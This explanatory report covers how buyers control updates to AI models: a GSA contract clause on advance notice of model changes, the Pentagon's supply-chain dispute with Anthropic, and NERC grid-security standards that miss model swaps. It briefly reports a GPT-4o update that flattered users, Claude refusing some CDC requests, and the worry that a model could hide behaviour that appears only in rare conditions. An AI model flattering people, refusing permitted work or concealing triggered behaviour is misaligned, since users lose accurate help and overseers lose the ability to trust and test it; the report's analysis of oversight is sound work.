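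The 90-day rule on preserving logs applies only after a security incident. The draft's definition of an incident comes from a federal information-security law, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement points out that it does not specifically address AI failures. If an AI system gave a wrong answer about an electrical transformer and no intruder was involved, the error would probably not count as an incident, so an agency should export its records regularly.

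### A replaced model under the June text

Suppose the Bureau of Reclamation buys the control-room assistant through GSA, on a contract with the June wording, and the supplier plans to replace the model on 1 March 2027. The supplier must write to the contracting officer by 30 January, explaining the new model's drawbacks and how it evaluated the model. The Bureau also gets a period to try the new model while the old one is still running.

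A month is long enough for the Bureau to mark about 2,300 of the new model's answers, the number needed to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, if it has already marked the old model's answers.

If the new model performs poorly, the Bureau can complain, suspend its use or start ending the contract. But the notice terms do not let the Bureau refuse the replacement, and the supplier does not have to wait for its approval. The notice terms also do not require the Bureau to test the new model, which goes live on 1 March even if nobody opens the supplier's letter.

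The other deadline covers faults that emerge later. The supplier has seven days to report a change that makes answers less truthful, degrades performance or weakens safeguards. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the problem, so a supplier that never tests its product may never have anything to report. The deadline would have worked reasonably well for the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI's staff noticed the problem within days, but it would do little about an error rate that had doubled without the supplier noticing.

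Suppliers can make emergency changes without the 30-day wait if they give notice quickly, which is sensible for security fixes. Smaller changes are harder to classify. A new filter or lower numerical precision might be a material change to the model, but the supplier might consider it routine maintenance and not report it.

Will reports that the final clause still includes the seven-day notice. Will does not mention the 30-day notice, so an agency should check its own contract before counting on a month to test.

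### Whether a contractor can bind the model's developer

The contractor often does not make the model. It may be a small software firm that rents a model from a much larger developer on standard terms, which the developer will not renegotiate for one customer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argues that such a contractor "will frequently have no knowledge of model changes" unless the developer publishes release notes. The contractor could then be in breach because the developer had not disclosed a change. The June draft let the contractor either pass the duties down to the developer by contract or get a signed attestation from it, but the Coalition says the large developers do not provide either for individual customers.

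This is the strongest objection to the clause, and for a small firm it is probably correct. But the Coalition's remedy would go too far. It wanted contractors to report only what they knew or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures, so a developer that disclosed nothing would relieve everyone below it of the duty to give notice. Contractors can also find out more than the Coalition suggests, because some hosts return the token probabilities needed for cheap hourly checks.

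The final clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors. A small firm whose developer refused its request for advance notice would have a reasonable defence, but the agency would still have no notice. The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accept. That is a much better idea, because a developer can ignore a ten-person software firm more easily than the US government.

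The other main objection is that commercial services change constantly, and suppliers do not want to maintain a separate version for the government. Thirty days' notice would be unworkable for every adjustment, but it seems modest for a whole new model. Running two versions side by side for a month costs something, but Amazon's cloud listed one retired Claude model for much longer than that.

Developers could refuse to sell to agencies on these terms, and the Coalition warns of a "chilling effect". GSA therefore had to weigh better control over updates against access to the best models. Access may well matter more for a drafting tool, but an agency buying an assistant for a dam's control room is usually better off with a slightly worse model that changes on schedule.

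### Detecting and punishing a breach

The clause relies first on the supplier to report its own violations within 72 hours. The government can also run automated tests without warning, using questions it keeps secret. Suppliers dislike the secrecy, but it stops them from tuning a model to pass. A weekly test could catch a large drop in quality even if the supplier says nothing. But someone at the Bureau has to write the questions and mark the answers, and contracting officers specialise in purchasing, not in testing AI. Without a testing programme, the agency will mostly depend on its staff noticing that the model's answers have changed.

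Under federal purchasing rules, a contracting officer who learns of a breach usually starts by sending a "cure notice", a letter that identifies the failure and traditionally gives the supplier at least ten days to correct it. A supplier cannot give advance notice of a change it has already made, but the officer could ask it to restore the old model or pay for a late test. Asking for the old model back may be the closest an agency can get to a right of rollback, though the supplier cannot restore a model that the developer has retired.

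The officer can suspend the assistant in the meantime. If the supplier does not fix the breach, the officer can terminate the contract for cause, which goes on the supplier's record for other agencies to see. The supplier can challenge the decision before an appeals board or a court. If it wins, the decision normally becomes a termination for the government's convenience, and the supplier gets paid for the work it has done. A supplier that lied about its compliance could also face a fraud suit.

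Under the June draft, a supplier could be liable for shutdown costs only if it breached the "unbiased AI principles", for example by supplying a model that was untruthful or partisan. Failing to give the 30-day notice would lead only to ordinary contract remedies. The liability rule was mainly political, but because the principles included factual accuracy, it could have covered an update that made a control-room assistant less reliable.

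The final cap keeps these costs fairly small. If the Bureau's order is worth $600,000 a year, the supplier's liability for shutdown costs stops at $150,000. If moving to another product costs $250,000, the Bureau pays the remaining $100,000. It also has to manage without the assistant while it finds a replacement. Suppliers know that many agencies would probably prefer to negotiate, especially if their staff had come to depend on the product.

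### Buyers outside the federal government

The clause applies to purchases through GSA, which does not regulate power companies. A private utility that buys the same assistant with its own money gets no notice or test period under the clause. Selling electricity to a federal building would not change that, because the utility's AI would be an internal tool, which the final clause excludes unless a contracting officer decides otherwise.

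Some public utilities, such as a city waterworks or the state-owned Santee Cooper, might be able to buy an AI product with the clause already attached. The March draft defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA under two sections of federal law, one of which lets state and local governments buy information technology from GSA's catalogue. The utility would still need to confirm that the supplier accepts state and local orders and that the protections apply to its own order.

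Private utilities can copy the wording for free. They lack GSA's bargaining power, but a developer that already gives federal customers 30 days' notice could send the same notice to a power company with little extra effort. Utilities would benefit less if developers put government customers on a separate service with its own update schedule. A utility that borrows the June text should add a right to stay on the old model until the new one passes its tests, and a duty for the developer to keep the old version available for some weeks after the switch.

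## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over control of a deployed model

The Pentagon already had much of the control over updates that a utility would want. Anthropic's language model, Claude, did not change once installed on the Pentagon's national security systems, and each replacement version went through tests before the military approved it. In March 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because the company might alter the model or switch it off. Two courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite results on that decision.

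### The contract disagreement

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the military banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI.

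Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and the company refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first of its kind for an American company. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

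The Pentagon worried that commanders could not plan on using a tool whose supplier might object during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

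### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
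| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, and the data on it |
| Court that ruled | A federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2-1 on 25 September 2026 |

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic added new data.

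Anthropic answered that it could do none of this, and the government produced no contrary evidence in the California case. The company's role ended when it delivered the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. It could not see the military's questions, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each question a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two bans.

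By August the government had largely dropped the claim about remote access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a new version before delivering it.

That possibility is much harder to rule out. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances could pass thousands of test questions, especially if the testers do not know which circumstances to try. Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeals hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But both concerns apply to every developer's models, so the argument depends on whether Anthropic deserves less trust than its competitors. The Pentagon did not explain in its record why its own tests would be inadequate.

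Michael's warning applies more to an ordinary hosted assistant than to Claude Gov. In the control-room example, the supplier can replace the model overnight or turn it off. Anthropic turned off its hosted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, although the government ordered it to.

### The appeals court's ruling

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reasoning on the supply-chain law went roughly as follows:

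1. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use can simply mean to refuse. The law therefore covers a supplier with good motives.
2. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these have stopped it from doing tasks for government users on more than one occasion. The dispute over the operation abroad also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.
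3. Anthropic may have no "kill switch", but it shapes each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever.
4. The Pentagon could make a clean break without first examining every contractor's every use of Claude.

The third step matters most for model updates. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). For the majority, the supplier's influence over the next version was enough, even if the supplier could not change the one already running. The majority is right that an army will want new models. Still, a customer that can test and reject a new version has a real check on its supplier, and can keep using the old version while it looks for another supplier.

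Past refusals are also less worrying than they sound. In California the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy on AI safety. According to the court's timeline, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, although the company had advocated restrictions since its founding. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh reproduces the timeline in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

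Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that any company replacing it would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Her reading fits the list of verbs better, but the majority's better fits the phrase "any person", which is broader than the word "adversary" in the other law.

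### The California ruling and the request for a rehearing

A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin had ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in California. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond first, and misused section 3252. Officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

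The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that section's definition is narrower. But on free speech, the two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from much the same events.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Unless the court changes the result, the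 section 4713 exclusion remains in force.

### What the courts left undecided

The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that insists on restricting its product. It did not find that Anthropic had tampered with a running model, or order the company to remove its restrictions or hand over its weights. Neither court set a general rule on who may change, restrict or switch off a deployed model.

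CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law against foreign spying into a way to pressure vendors over ordinary licence terms. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, criticises Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) for discounting the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

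CCIA's fear is reasonable for defence contractors, since many software licences restrict how customers may use the product. But an agency would still have to make the written findings on national security, and a court could review them. The ruling gives a private electric utility no power over its suppliers. A utility that wants control over a model has to get it by contract or run the model itself.

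### Frozen copies and supplier-run services

Claude Gov was a frozen copy, meaning its weights stayed the same until the customer accepted a new model. Most commercial assistants are supplier-run services, so the supplier can change the model for all customers at once.

A frozen copy can stay certified for as long as the operator wants, provided nobody changes the instructions, tools, filters or data around it without a further check. It also keeps working if the supplier goes out of business or the internet connection fails. But the operator has to buy suitable computers, protect the weights from theft and employ people who can run the system. A large utility could probably manage this, but a small water company would struggle.

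The frozen copy also misses improvements. If a utility replaces its model once a year and the supplier's fixes arrive evenly over that year, the utility waits an average of six months for each fix. But an engineer has to spend two weeks marking test answers only once a year, not after every update.

A supplier-run service gets the fixes immediately, but each one can make the utility's certification out of date. Some updates also make the model worse, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

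Operators can often get some of the benefits of both. Anthropic told the California court that developers cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it. But they can fix many security problems outside the model, for example with a better filter or tighter permissions. A utility could freeze the weights for a year and update the software around them every month. It would still need to test each new filter, but this is much less work than testing a new model. Fixes to the weights would have to wait, unless a flaw was serious enough to justify switching the assistant off.

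### Contract terms for controlling a model

A customer that cannot run its own copy of the model can ask for some of the same protection in its contract. The terms below address different concerns, so a customer may need more than one.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | Worry it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | To keep serving one exact version until an agreed date | The supplier replaces the model without telling anyone | The version may contain known flaws, and the customer may be unable to verify that it is the one running |
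| Escrow | To leave a copy of the weights and the necessary software with a neutral third party, which releases it after an agreed event | The supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws the service | The customer needs computers and staff to run the copy |
| Customer approval of updates | To wait for the customer's consent before switching it to a new version | The new version performs worse at the customer's work | A slow customer may delay an urgent security fix |

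Version pinning is the cheapest of these for a supplier that already keeps old versions available. The contract should name an exact version rather than an alias such as "latest", and cover the standing instructions and filters as well as the weights.

Requiring customer approval gives the customer more control than the 30 days' notice in GSA's June draft, because the old model stays in place until the customer agrees. The requirement needs an exception for urgent fixes and a time limit of perhaps 60 days, so the supplier does not have to run an old model indefinitely for one customer.

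Escrow of the model's weights is probably the hardest protection to get, though it sounds like the most complete. The weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. The parties may also disagree about whether the conditions for releasing the copy have been met, particularly if the supplier cut off the service because it believed the customer had broken the terms. Even if the utility won that dispute, it would need time to get the model running. For an assistant that only gives advice, practised staff and a second, tested model are a better use of the money.

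None of these terms would have resolved the Pentagon's dispute. The Pentagon already had a fixed copy of the model and tested each replacement, but it objected to the limits Anthropic had written into the contract and to any the company might train into later versions. A customer with the same concerns has to agree on permitted uses before it signs, then test for both refusals and wrong answers. An electric utility could include 200 ordinary questions about disabling protective relays in its acceptance test and reject any version that refuses more than two of them.

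## Mandatory security standards for the North American power grid

An electric utility has to negotiate for control over its supplier's updates, but much of its other security is compulsory. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards bind the companies that own or run the high-voltage grid, and a single violation can cost more than $1 million a day. The standards are good at keeping outside software away from the circuit breakers. They cover the quality of that software's answers much less, so a supplier can usually replace a language model without triggering any of the standards.

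### From first draft to fine

A team of volunteers, mostly engineers and security staff from utilities, drafts each standard for NERC. The industry then comments and votes. A standard needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that one kind of company cannot outvote the rest. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a given subject, but it does not write the text.

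This gives the rules technical credibility, but it is slow. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), the final draft of the next standard on changes to computer systems, records that NERC approved the original request for public posting in March 2016 and that the industry went through five rounds of comment and voting between 2021 and 2023. FERC approved the standard in March 2026, and utilities do not have to follow it until 2028. The project began before researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

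Six regional organisations audit utilities on NERC's behalf. At least every three years, they examine the companies that run the main control centres. Utilities report many violations themselves before an audit, which usually lowers the fine. The regional organisation proposes a penalty, NERC files it with FERC, and it takes effect after 30 days unless FERC steps in. In Canada, enforcement is up to the provinces.

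Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine to about $1.6 million per violation per day, but actual fines are far smaller. In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty, a record at the time, for 127 CIP violations by a company it did not name. The press identified the company as Duke Energy, for which $10 million is roughly four hours of revenue. The penalty averaged about $79,000 per violation, although some violations had gone on for years.

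### Which systems the standards cover

Utilities start by sorting their equipment under CIP-002. The control centres that run the largest parts of the grid are "high impact". Big power plants, important substations and many other control centres are "medium", and the rest is "low". Under NERC's 15-minute test, equipment gets a rating only if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes.

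The control-room assistant probably falls outside the standards under this test, because staff can look up procedures themselves if it stops working. Wrong answers are a harder case, because an engineer who follows bad advice in an emergency and switches off the wrong line could harm the grid well within 15 minutes. The utility would reply that the engineer made the decision and had other information, which is a fair argument but a weaker one if staff have stopped checking what the assistant tells them.

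Utilities also have a practical reason to prefer this reading. If the assistant did count, they would have to apply the CIP standards to computers in a supplier's data centre, which they do not control and may not be allowed to inspect.

Small power companies face lighter rules. A company with only low-impact systems is exempt from CIP-010, the standard on system changes, so it does not have to keep a baseline. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger protections for low-impact systems in standard CIP-003-11 (Federal Register, 2026). These mostly concern remote access and malicious network traffic, and would not reveal that an AI model had been replaced.

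A low rating can also be misleading. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultancy's summary of a report by FERC's staff, describes several generating companies that had each rated their own systems as low impact, although an affiliate or contractor controlled their plants from one place and the plants together met the criteria for medium impact. These cases did not involve AI, but AI could easily produce similar ones. If one supplier sold the same AI agent to twenty small power companies, a faulty update could reach all twenty on the same day. The standards do not require the supplier to rate anything, even though it would see all the plants while each company would see only its own.

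### Access to systems and documents

CIP-004 governs who may use high- and medium-impact systems. Utilities must train people, check their backgrounds and approve their access based on need. Utilities must also confirm every quarter that everyone with access still has an approval on file, and remove access within 24 hours when someone leaves.

These personnel requirements don't fit an AI agent very well, since software has no criminal record and cannot attend a training course. According to an opinion article on the industry site Energy Central, some people have suggested treating agents like staff who have passed these checks. The article rejects the idea, arguing that nobody can definitively audit a language model or permanently fix its faults, so an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid. The objection to copying the human procedure is sound, though "never"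 may be too strong given how quickly the technology is improving. A background check is useful because a person's character normally changes slowly, but an agent's behaviour can change whenever its supplier replaces the model.

CIP-004 also covers access to sensitive information about protected systems, and these rules matter more for the control-room assistant. *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information*, a presentation by the regional organisation Texas RE, describes this as actionable information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to the grid. A device name on its own does not count, but a network diagram marked with addresses and firewall settings probably would. An assistant might well retrieve such a diagram to explain an equipment fault.

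Utilities may keep such documents in the cloud. Texas RE's *Grid Transformation* lists the two standards that apply, CIP-004 on access and CIP-011 on protecting the information. A utility would therefore have to approve any of the supplier's staff who could open and read the documents, but not a new model that reads them after an update, because the permissions stay the same.

### Hardening and event logs

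High- and medium-impact systems generally sit behind an electronic perimeter that blocks any traffic the utility has not approved. CIP-005 sets the rules for the perimeter, and CIP-007 covers the computers inside it. Utilities must close network ports they do not need, control passwords and defend against malware. They must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, then install each relevant patch or write a plan for reducing the risk within another 35 days. This gives utilities much more time for testing than federal agencies, which get three days for the most dangerous flaws.

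For AI, this is the strongest part of the standards, because it requires a barrier between an outside assistant and the breakers, whichever model the supplier runs. The protection is weaker if the utility has given an agent permission to operate equipment.

The logging rules are less helpful. CIP-007 requires records of successful and failed logins and of any malware found, and control centres must generally keep these records for 90 days. After a switching error, the logs could show that an engineer had logged in at 2 a.m., but they would not have to include what he asked an AI assistant, how it answered or which model was running.

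A newer standard, CIP-015-1, will add some evidence by requiring utilities to monitor traffic inside the perimeter. MRO (2026), the regional organisation for the Midwest, lists it among FERC's recent orders. FERC has also told NERC to extend the standard to some access-control systems outside the perimeter. The monitoring might detect an agent inside the perimeter that began contacting a controller it had never used, but if an agent sent worse commands to its usual controllers, its traffic would look normal.

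### A model update under CIP-010-4

CIP-010-4, the version now in force, comes closest to a rule on updates. A utility must have a baseline for each high- or medium-impact system, and must authorise and document any change that departs from it. The table shows how the baseline's five parts apply to a new model in the hosted assistant and to new weights for a model on a server inside the utility's perimeter.

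| Part of the baseline | Supplier replaces the hosted model | Utility loads new weights on its own server |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware, with its version | No change | No change |
| Commercial or open-source software, with its version | No change, because staff use the same web browser | Changes if the weights come with a new version of the product |
| Custom software | No change | Unclear, if the utility trained the weights itself |
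| Network ports that others can reach | No change | Normally no change |
| Security patches | No change | No change, unless the supplier includes a patch |

Updating the hosted model changes none of the five baseline items. Even if the engineer's computer is a high-impact system, everything installed on it stays the same. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* also notes that a supplier's model update can leave the baseline unchanged.

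If the model runs on the utility's own server, the answer depends on whether weights count as software. A supplier could argue that they are data the program reads, like a spreadsheet. CrowdStrike treated its detection rules as data in 2024, and an update to them crashed its customers' computers. A utility would be wise to treat new weights as a new software version, since they determine nearly everything the product does, but another utility could reasonably decide not to until NERC or FERC settles the question.

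If the new weights do count, the utility must authorise the change, update its baseline within 30 days, and check that the change has not damaged the security controls required by CIP-005 and CIP-007. For a high-impact system, it must test the change beforehand where technically feasible. It must also verify the identity of the software's source and the integrity of the files, if the source provides a way to do so.

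All of these steps concern security, so a tester could confirm that the firewall, passwords and login records still work, and then approve a new model that gets 5% of switching questions wrong when the old one might have got 1% wrong. The change would still meet the standard, because the standard's purpose is to prevent unauthorised changes that could let someone compromise the grid's computers.

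A utility can add the model's version, standing instructions and tool permissions to its own baseline. But NERC states that the terms "program" and "plan" add no requirements beyond those in the standard, so a utility is unlikely to be fined for skipping one of these extra checks.

### What CIP-010-5 changes

FERC approved CIP-010-5 and ten other revised standards on 19 March 2026 in Order 919. The order's main purpose is to let utilities use virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software and can move between physical servers. Fixed baselines do not suit these machines. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) says that the revision broadens change management "beyond a baseline-only configuration".

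The new standards become mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after the order took effect. That date is probably 1 July 2028, because the order took effect 60 days after publication. Counting from the day FERC issued the order would give 1 April 2028. Utilities can adopt the standards early, at six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, if they notify their regional organisation.

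CIP-010-5 drops the five-part baseline and requires utilities to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. A model update changes an AI system's behaviour and often little else, but the rule covers only the behaviour of security controls. The control-room assistant is not a security control, so changing its model still needs no authorisation.

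| Change | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier replaces the model behind a hosted assistant | Not covered | Not covered |
| Utility installs a new version of an AI product inside the perimeter | Covered, because the software version changes | Covered only if it alters a security control |
| Utility loads new weights into the same product | Unclear | Covered only if it alters a security control |
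| Supplier changes the model in a malware detector inside the perimeter | Covered if the software version changes | Covered, because the detector is a security control |
| Utility opens a new network port for an AI agent | Covered | Covered |

The new wording may therefore be weaker than the old for ordinary AI products. A utility now has to authorise a new version of a maintenance-prediction program simply because the version number has changed. From 2028 it could skip the authorisation if it decides that the update does not alter any security control. However, NERC lists software updates among the changes that "may" alter a control, so a cautious utility will probably continue to review all of them. The standard also includes the phrase "as defined by the Responsible Entity", which seems to leave much of the judgement to the utility.

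The new wording better covers AI that does security work. Under CIP-010-5, a supplier that changed the model inside a malware detector would be altering a security control, even if the version number stayed the same. The rule would probably also cover a file like the one CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. But NERC accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically, so a utility could apparently approve a supplier's automatic updates once and then let them all through.

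CIP-010-5 also comes slightly closer to requiring rollback. After an authorised change, the utility must verify that the affected security controls still work. NERC suggests, as evidence, records showing that the controls remained effective, that the utility corrected them or that it "reversed" the change, but this example does not oblige the utility to keep the old version. CIP-009, on recovery plans, does require utilities to back up the information they need to restore a protected system. That could include the old weights of a model on the utility's own server, but the utility cannot back up a hosted model.

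So CIP-010-5 does not close the gap. NERC could have closed it by adding a category for changes to any software whose output staff rely on to operate the grid. If that would go beyond the cybersecurity scope of the CIP standards, NERC could instead add a test of the assistant's answers to its rules on how staff operate the grid and how utilities train them.

### Exceptions for "black box" systems

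Order 919 also changes what happens when equipment cannot meet a requirement. At present, a utility can apply for an exception if compliance is not technically feasible, and it must propose another way to protect the system. Under the new standards, the utility will decide for itself whether a requirement is beyond a system's capability, but it must document the reason and choose an alternative. NERC gives the example of a "black box" device with few settings the customer can change.

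Many AI products fit that description. If a supplier's AI appliance could not record security events in the required way, the utility could document the limitation and monitor the network around the appliance instead.

Utilities argued that the old approval process delayed useful security measures. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electric companies, said some emerging technologies cannot fully meet the CIP requirements. NERC expected the number of exceptions to change little, because it had been stable for years. FERC was not convinced, because the new wording applies to six requirements that previously allowed no exceptions, and nobody knew how utilities would use it.

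FERC therefore told NERC to set clear criteria and require utilities to report each exception, but it did not restore advance approval. It also wants an annual report with anonymous totals, including the types of equipment involved. The first report is due 12 months after the standards become mandatory, which probably means mid-2029. It could show whether utilities are using the exception for AI products, though by then those products may have been in service for years.

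### Procurement under CIP-013

CIP-013 is the natural place for a rule about suppliers. It requires utilities to have a plan for managing the security risks of what they buy for high- and medium-impact systems. In the current version, CIP-013-2, the plan must address six subjects:

- notice of security incidents that the supplier has identified
- cooperation in responding to those incidents
- notice when a supplier's employee should no longer have access
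- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
- checks that software and patches are genuine and intact
- control of the supplier's remote access

Advance notice of a new model is not among them.

The standard is also weak on the promises it does cover. A note under requirement R2 excludes "the actual terms and conditions of a procurement contract" and "vendor performance and adherence to a contract" from its scope. CIP-010 has the same note beside its rule on checking where software comes from. An auditor can therefore check whether the utility followed its plan, but the standard does not cover whether the supplier agreed to the terms or met them. A utility could ask for 30 days' notice of each new model, record that the supplier refused, and still buy the product.

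FERC deliberately limited the first supply-chain standard. When it ordered the standard in 2016, it told NERC not to impose duties on suppliers or reopen existing contracts, because its power under section 215 covers only the users, owners and operators of the grid. Small utilities also lack bargaining power with suppliers. But utilities can choose not to buy a product, so the standard could have barred them from using one in a high-impact system unless the contract included certain terms.

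Utilities can still be penalized for a supplier's mistakes under other standards. In 2018 a utility that the press later identified as Pacific Gas and Electric agreed to a $2.7 million penalty after a contractor copied data about the utility's critical systems to its own network, where more than 30,000 records were exposed to the internet for 70 days. The utility is liable in such cases because it has its own duty to protect the information. It has no matching duty to ensure that an AI model gives sound advice, so a supplier's bad update would not lead to the same kind of fine.

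In September 2025 FERC ordered NERC to strengthen the supply-chain rules within 18 months. The new standards will still bind only utilities. They must improve how utilities identify, assess and respond to suppliers' risks, and extend protection to other devices on the same protected networks. The standards could make utilities reassess a supplier during a contract, not only at purchase, which would suit AI much better. NERC's deadline is in spring 2027, and the standards will then need FERC's approval and a transition period.

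### The October 2026 audit findings

FERC staff lead a few CIP audits each year and publish the lessons without naming the companies. Their report of 13 October 2026 covers AI tools, which it calls "super intelligence" tools. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as the report's examples.

The auditors found AI assistants increasingly embedded in "CIP-networked environments". According to Ampyx Cyber, utilities generally had them under control but handled their access in different ways. The staff linked the assistants to three CIP-004 requirements, which cover granting access, removing it and protecting sensitive information. The audits covered several companies, so they cannot show how common the assistants are across the industry.

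The report creates no new duty. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the previous year's edition, states that the staff's views are "not binding on the Commission". But the standards the staff cite are binding, so a utility that let Copilot open protected network diagrams without proper approval could be in breach of CIP-004.

The staff can use existing rules by treating AI as a matter of access. But an access approval can also become outdated, for example if Copilot gains a feature that lets it send emails or a new model that follows hidden instructions more readily. Ampyx Cyber proposes seven kinds of change that should make a utility reconsider its decision, including wider permissions, new data connections and a new model version. For a new version, it suggests recording the model's identifier and date, the test results and the decision on whether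 to roll back.

The list is good, and most of it would cost little to follow. Wider permissions and new connections are the most urgent items because they can allow a read-only tool to take actions. A small utility could review those changes before they take effect and give a replacement model a shorter test, as long as the assistant only gave advice. Ampyx Cyber sells CIP consulting and stands to gain if utilities take on more of this work, but the auditors' findings support its basic concern.

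### Standards for the cloud

Much of the difficulty arises because the standards assume that a utility can inspect the computers it depends on. A utility can list the software on a server in its own building, but not on the thousands of machines among which a cloud service moves its work. Utilities have therefore mostly kept their high- and medium-impact systems out of the cloud.

Order 919 does not address cloud services. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, asked FERC to deal with them in the order, but FERC replied that they were outside the scope of the proceeding. NERC has a separate project on cloud services, with a proposed "100-series" of CIP standards that would run alongside the existing ones. Utilities cannot rely on the new standards until the industry has voted on them and FERC has approved them.

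The 100-series is probably the best opportunity to cover hosted models. Its drafters have to decide how a utility can show that it controls software running on someone else's computers. Listing every component would be impractical, but they could require the utility to obtain notice of major changes, keep its own test results and have a tested way of working without the service. If a cloud company refused to give notice, NERC could not fine it but could forbid utilities to use its service in high-impact systems, which would give the company a commercial reason to agree.

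The drafters may prefer to rely on certificates from outside assessors, because utilities would otherwise send hundreds of similar questionnaires to the same few cloud companies. That would be reasonable for the data centres. A model's certificate, however, would need to name the version assessed and lapse when the supplier replaced it, or it could end up covering a version that nobody had assessed.

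### New York's order on AI in utilities

The federal standards do not cover local distribution lines, gas or water, which are regulated by the states. New York's Public Service Commission issued an AI reporting order on 17 September 2026, in Case 26-M-0552. It covers 12 electric, gas and water utilities, including Con Edison, National Grid and Central Hudson. Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order* quotes the order's main terms.

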